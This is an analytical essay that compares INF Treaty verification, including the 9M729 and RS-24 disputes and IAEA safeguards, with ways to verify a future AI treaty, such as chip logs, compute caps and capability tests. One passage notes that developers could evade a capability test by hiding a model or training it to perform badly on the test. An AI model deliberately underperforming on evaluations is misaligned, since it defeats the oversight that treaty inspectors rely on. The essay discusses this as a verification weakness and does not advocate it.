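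Krepon guesses that Russia's generals, like their Soviet predecessors, resented Gorbachev for giving up the missiles, and that Putin agreed to get them back. He calls this speculative. If he is right, the two violations were different in kind. The Soviet Union had wanted a radar and put it in a convenient place, while Russia wanted the missiles that the INF Treaty prohibited, and American officials had much less to offer in exchange for them.

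The other potential dispute concerned Russia's RS-24 missile. START I prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile, and a country could not avoid this rule by altering a missile slightly and calling it a new type. Russia did more or less that in 2007, when it tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new missile, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf say that this would normally have counted as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it could not otherwise have kept. The United States decided not to press the issue. Because the two missiles looked the same, the treaty's commission agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint or something similar and attach a red-painted box to the front of the missile's container, so that inspectors could tell them apart.

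The comparison suggests that governments do not judge violations mainly by their military importance. The RS-24 added more to Russia's forces than the 9M729 had by 2018, yet Russia only had to apply some red paint to resolve the dispute. Russia had declared the RS-24 openly, and the United States was willing to accept it. A commission can find a technical formula when both governments want one, but it could not have found one for the 9M729 while the United States insisted on eliminating the missile and Russia insisted on keeping it.

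### Whom the evidence had to convince

Nitze's standard covers only whether the United States would know in time, and the monitoring did worse at convincing other countries. Russia never accepted the American finding, and the NATO allies endorsed it without reservation only in December 2018, nearly five years after American officials first briefed them and after Trump had said he was leaving the treaty. That October, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, would still say only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment". The Congressional Research Service took this to mean that the allies were still less certain than Washington.

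An impartial inspection body might have done better. Baker notes that national intelligence agencies supply most of the tips about secret nuclear sites. He suggests that the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections may still be valuable because other countries are more likely to believe its findings than those of agencies with secret methods and national loyalties. The INF Treaty had no such body, so the two parties made all the inspections and judged the results themselves.

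Whether inspections after 2001 would have saved the treaty depends on what kind they were. Extending the old ones would probably have achieved little. American teams would have kept checking declared sites for missiles that had already been destroyed, and monitoring a factory for a different kind of weapon from the 9M729. The main benefit might have been to keep the Commission meeting regularly, as it had when it met more than 20 times while the inspections lasted. Those meetings could have let the United States ask about the tests quietly before it had to make an accusation.

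New kinds of inspection, such as measuring the fuel tank of an opened missile, would have had a better chance. The Congressional Research Service suggests another method, in which the United States would list the suspect flights, Russia would share its data from them, and the two sides would examine the data together. Russia would have had to agree to either, and a government hiding a banned missile would have had good reason to refuse. But a refusal would have been informative, and might have persuaded the allies sooner. The parties could have set up such procedures without a new treaty, because the Commission had the authority to agree on measures to improve the existing one. But the Commission did not meet between 2000 and November 2016.

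## How could an AI treaty survive technological change?

The Special Verification Commission could have adapted the INF Treaty to new missiles. An AI treaty would need to adapt far more often, since AI changes much faster than cruise missiles. Baker proposes that governments prepare the means of verification before they need them, and start with a small system that can grow. Matthijs Maas concentrates on how to write rules for technology that does not exist yet. Both ideas would help governments that want a treaty to last, but they would probably do much less to restrain a government that wants what the treaty bans.

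### Checking the chips

Baker considers treaties that would set rules for training large AI models on thousands of specialised chips. AI progress comes from better algorithms, more data and more compute (the amount of calculation that goes into a model), and he thinks compute is the easiest to track. The chips would have a built-in mechanism, such as a tamper-evident log of their activity. Inspectors would visit data centres to confirm that the declared chips were there and that nobody had interfered with the mechanism. They could then use the logs to check whether anyone had trained a model in breach of the rules.

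Such a system would need technology that was not ready when Baker wrote in 2023. Companies and governments will resist inspections that might expose their models and data, so engineers would have to develop checks that are private, secure and affordable. Baker is fairly optimistic about the remaining obstacles because governments dealt with similar ones in nuclear arms control. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. Under New START, each side opened the front of a missile for the other's inspectors but laid a soft cover over the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Baker estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost roughly the same as nuclear inspections or less. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had about $150 million for verification in 2022. But his estimate covers only very large training runs in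 data centres, and it assumes that nobody can use ordinary chips to get around the rules.

He also wants governments to set up a limited verification system first, with the authority to expand it. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The first American-Soviet arms treaties relied on national technical means alone, the INF Treaty added inspections for intermediate-range missiles, and START I extended inspections to the long-range missiles that mattered more to both countries. By this account, the INF Treaty was useful partly because it gave both countries practice with inspections.

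The history of nuclear test bans suggests that governments can begin building verification systems even before a treaty is in force. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative*, an article on arms control and AI, that the gap mattered because seismology was limited at the time. Governments have since spent more than two decades building a network of 300 sensor stations for a test ban treaty that has never entered into force. Baker notes that the network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

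### How nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's programme

Baker's evidence for flexibility comes mainly from nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly making them. From the early 1970s, standard agreements required countries to declare their nuclear material, which inspectors then measured to make sure none had gone missing. The inspectors seem to have done this well, since Baker finds no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these safeguards. But the negotiators had not designed the agreements to uncover secret facilities, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built some without the inspectors noticing.

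According to the experts Baker cites, the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report any secret facilities. They also thought most countries would find it too difficult to produce nuclear material on their own. They believed no government would let inspectors search freely, and that the IAEA had no good way of finding hidden sites anyway. Some of these assumptions were wrong from the start, and others became outdated. After the Gulf War in 1991, the world learned that Iraq had come close to making a nuclear weapon, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting.

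The IAEA found that it already had the authority to demand design information earlier and to take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of uranium processing, and it began using these neglected powers. Inspecting a wider range of sites required a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, which each country had to accept separately. More than half of the countries concerned had accepted it when Baker wrote, but many had not. He notes that improvements came fastest where the agency already had the authority to make them.

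This comparison is good evidence that granting authority in advance saves time. But the IAEA had held some of those powers for about 20 years and began to use them only after a near-disaster. The stronger system is also almost untested. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while the Additional Protocol applied to it. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries under both agreements had undeclared nuclear activities.

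Baker warns in a footnote that governments could also have used flexibility to weaken the safeguards, which the original negotiators worried about. If members can add inspections by majority vote, they can presumably remove them the same way. A treaty could make its rules harder to loosen than to tighten, but governments may hesitate to sign it for fear that its demands will only grow.

### Maas and innovation-proof governance

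Maas uses the term "innovation-proof governance" for rules that stay effective, or can adapt, as technology changes. In *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI* (2019), he argues that the debate on military AI had focused too narrowly on lethal autonomous weapons. Rules that only preserve human control over those weapons might miss other dangerous uses of AI.

He distinguishes two ways new technology can disrupt a legal regime. Direct disruption happens when a new capability does not fit the existing legal categories. Indirect disruption happens when a new capability changes the risks or what governments want, even if everyone still agrees on what the rules mean.

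The INF Treaty can illustrate Maas's terms, though this analysis is not his own. He does not mention the treaty in the abstract of this paper or in that of its companion on nuclear arms control. The dispute over whether armed drones counted as cruise missiles is a case of direct disruption. The spread of intermediate-range missiles to countries near Russia is closer to indirect disruption, because it made the ban less attractive to Moscow without making the treaty's wording less clear. Better definitions could have settled the drone dispute but would not have changed which countries had missiles.

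The companion paper, *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence* (2019), draws three lessons from nuclear weapons. First, international norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them. Second, organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. Third, Maas expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to "normal accidents", which arise from a system's complexity even when nobody does anything unusual, so he regards promises of "meaningful human control" as largely inadequate. The first two lessons are about building support for a treaty, which flexible wording alone cannot do.

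Maas (2024), in *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a set of slides for a talk, reviews the available legal tools and their drawbacks. General principles of international law apply to any technology, but they are vague, and lawyers disagree about what they require of AI. Courts can interpret old treaties to cover new inventions, but this is slow and some interpretations would be absurd. Maas doubts, for example, that anyone could ban weapons in orbit by invoking the old Hague Conventions' rule against bombardment from balloons. Governments can amend a treaty or add a protocol, which is also slow. A new treaty can fit the technology better, but governments might not agree to one.

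Treaty drafters cannot simply wait until they understand the technology. Maas cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, but that it is hard to control once it is widespread.

Any wording also involves a compromise between breadth and clarity. Rayón-Viña (2026) writes in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* that general rules avoid obsolescence but "can become overly broad and thus inefficient", while courts and officials need precise procedures to apply a rule consistently. CNAS (2022), an American think tank, cites research finding that a weapons ban is more likely to work if it is narrow and clearly defines what it permits. This is a difficulty for Maas's approach, since a treaty may last because it is too vague for anyone to prove a violation.

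### A cap on compute

A hypothetical treaty bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations by chips) because its negotiators consider a model trained on that scale dangerous. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a developer would need only one twenty-seventh of the original compute for the same capability, or about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. If efficiency only doubled each year, the developer would need 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and the cap would still be eight times too high.

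Baker foresees this problem and suggests updating such a threshold as algorithms improve. Another possibility is to limit what a model can do. His example is a rule that stops training once a model reaches a certain level of skill at cyberattacks on an objective test. The table shows how each kind of rule would apply to four training runs in the third year.

| Training run in year three | Fixed cap of 10^26 | Cap lowered to 3.7 × 10^24 | Capability test |
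|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations, current algorithms | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| 5 × 10^24 operations, current algorithms | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| 5 × 10^24 operations, three-year-old algorithms | Allows a harmless model | Blocks a harmless model | Allows a harmless model |
| 3 × 10^24 operations, a secret algorithm twice as efficient | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if inspectors can test it properly |

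The capability test does best in the table, but it is also the easiest to cheat. A developer could hide the model, train it to do badly on the test, or improve it afterwards. The INF Treaty used both approaches, judging ballistic missiles by their visible test flights and cruise missiles by what they could do. The capability rule targeted the danger more directly, but it led to years of argument about the 9M729.

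A treaty with an adjustable compute cap must specify who can adjust it. In the safeguards system, members could approve new inspection technology by majority vote, but each country had to ratify any widening of the inspections' scope. Lowering a compute cap would widen the treaty's scope, so governments might insist on ratifying each change, in which case the cap would fall too slowly. They could write an automatic yearly reduction into the treaty, but they would have to guess how fast algorithms will improve.

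A falling cap would also cover more developers over time. At the assumed rate, it would fall to about 1.4 × 10^23 operations after six years. Many more data centres could reach that level, and eventually ordinary chips might too. Baker's estimate that inspections would be affordable depends on a narrow scope, so algorithmic progress could undermine his proposal even if governments kept updating the threshold. It would help if the cap triggered a safety review instead of a ban, because the harmless model in the table would then only be delayed. Baker describes such an agreement, in which high-risk training runs would need advance approval from an independent auditor.

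States could exploit exemptions under any of these rules. Suppose the treaty exempts medical research. A state laboratory trains a general-purpose model with 10^27 operations and declares it a tool for designing drugs. A military laboratory then adapts a copy using another 10^22 operations, far below the cap. Each step looks legal on its own, as each series of 9M729 tests did. To prove a violation, inspectors would have to show that the second model came from the first, just as the United States had to show that the tests used the same missile.

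A rule that counts all the training behind a model, including the training of any model it derives from, would close this gap in principle. Logs on the chips might help inspectors trace the copy. But the exemption would still depend on separating civilian from military uses. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), some contributors consider traditional arms control unsuitable for artificial general intelligence and propose an "AI cartel" that would draw the same distinction. The cartel would also need a way to follow a model from one use to the other.

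### If the parties no longer want the treaty

Many people would object that politics ended the INF Treaty and better drafting could not have saved it. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* attributes the recent collapse of several major treaties, including the INF Treaty, to a wider geopolitical breakdown. Podvig and Woolf also think politics mattered most. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) report that nearly 40 per cent of all arms control agreements have no oversight, which they call a political choice. If they are right, governments often leave out verification because they do not want it, and more advanced chips would not change their minds.

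The objection also applies to Maas's work, which Rayón-Viña finds less detailed on why those who benefit from secrecy or rapid change would accept limits. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States has publicly committed itself to winning an AI race. It cites the Trump administration's decision to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export rule, two days before it was due to take effect in May 2025. In an article for the same institute, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) contend that China favours international limits on AI because it intends to cheat while American law holds the United States to its promises. If so, the United States should refuse any treaty it cannot verify. Baker's chip inspections would then matter more, though a government that planned to cheat would have good reason to reject them.

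Rival governments may still sign a treaty that suits them both. Peczeli (2024) points out that great powers have often used arms control to lock in their advantages. But such a treaty is vulnerable to what Maas calls indirect disruption. If a new algorithm gave one country the chance to pull far ahead, the limits that had suited it a year earlier would hold it back.

A treaty's survival depends on technology as well as politics, because technology changes what governments want. An article in Lawfare says that violations and withdrawals have damaged arms control, but also that new technologies emerge too quickly for officials to keep lists of controlled items up to date. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the INF Treaty among agreements that succeeded for a time before technology or changing politics caused them to collapse.

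The political explanation for the INF Treaty's collapse is still the stronger one. A procedure for examining new missiles might have exposed the 9M729 sooner, but Russia would still have wanted the missile. The Commission was also idle for 16 years, which is a reason not to rely on flexible authority. Adaptable rules help most when governments want to keep a treaty but disagree about how it applies to something new, as in the RS-24 dispute, which the United States and Russia settled with red paint.

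### Where the missile comparison breaks down

A country developing a missile has to flight-test it, which other countries can watch, but it can train an AI model inside a building that looks like any other data centre. Baker notes that AI has no obvious equivalent of the uranium particles that inspectors can detect some distance from an enrichment plant. Nuclear inspectors also never had to judge compliance from computer code or the workings of a chip.

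The speed of deployment is a more serious difference. Russia deployed the 9M729 about eight years after its first known test, and even then it had to manufacture each missile. A trained model is a file, so its owner can copy it almost instantly and run it on any suitable computers. Monitoring that took five years to identify a violation was probably adequate for the 9M729, but it would be far too slow for a model that became dangerous on the day its training ended. An AI treaty would therefore have to rely much more on checks before and during training.

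It would also be much harder to undo a violation. Inspectors could watch a missile being destroyed, but nobody can confirm that a model has been destroyed by watching one copy being deleted, because others may remain. Even a model that passes inspection can gain new abilities from further training, whereas a missile's fuel tank stays the same size until someone rebuilds it. Reis and Göttsche (2025), in *We need to rethink AI regulation*, conclude that earlier approaches to arms control cannot keep up with innovation in AI, and recommend new control mechanisms. Maas likewise notes in his 2024 slides that safeguarding AI systems as the IAEA safeguards nuclear material would be difficult and require intensely intrusive oversight.

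AI may be easier to control than nuclear weapons in one respect only, the supply of chips. Baker points out that advanced chip production is highly concentrated, while uranium and the equipment for processing it are more widespread. Inspectors could count chips as they left a few factories, much as American inspectors checked what left the Votkinsk missile plant, and then track the chips to data centres. This would work only while dangerous models required large numbers of advanced chips, and more efficient algorithms would shorten that period.
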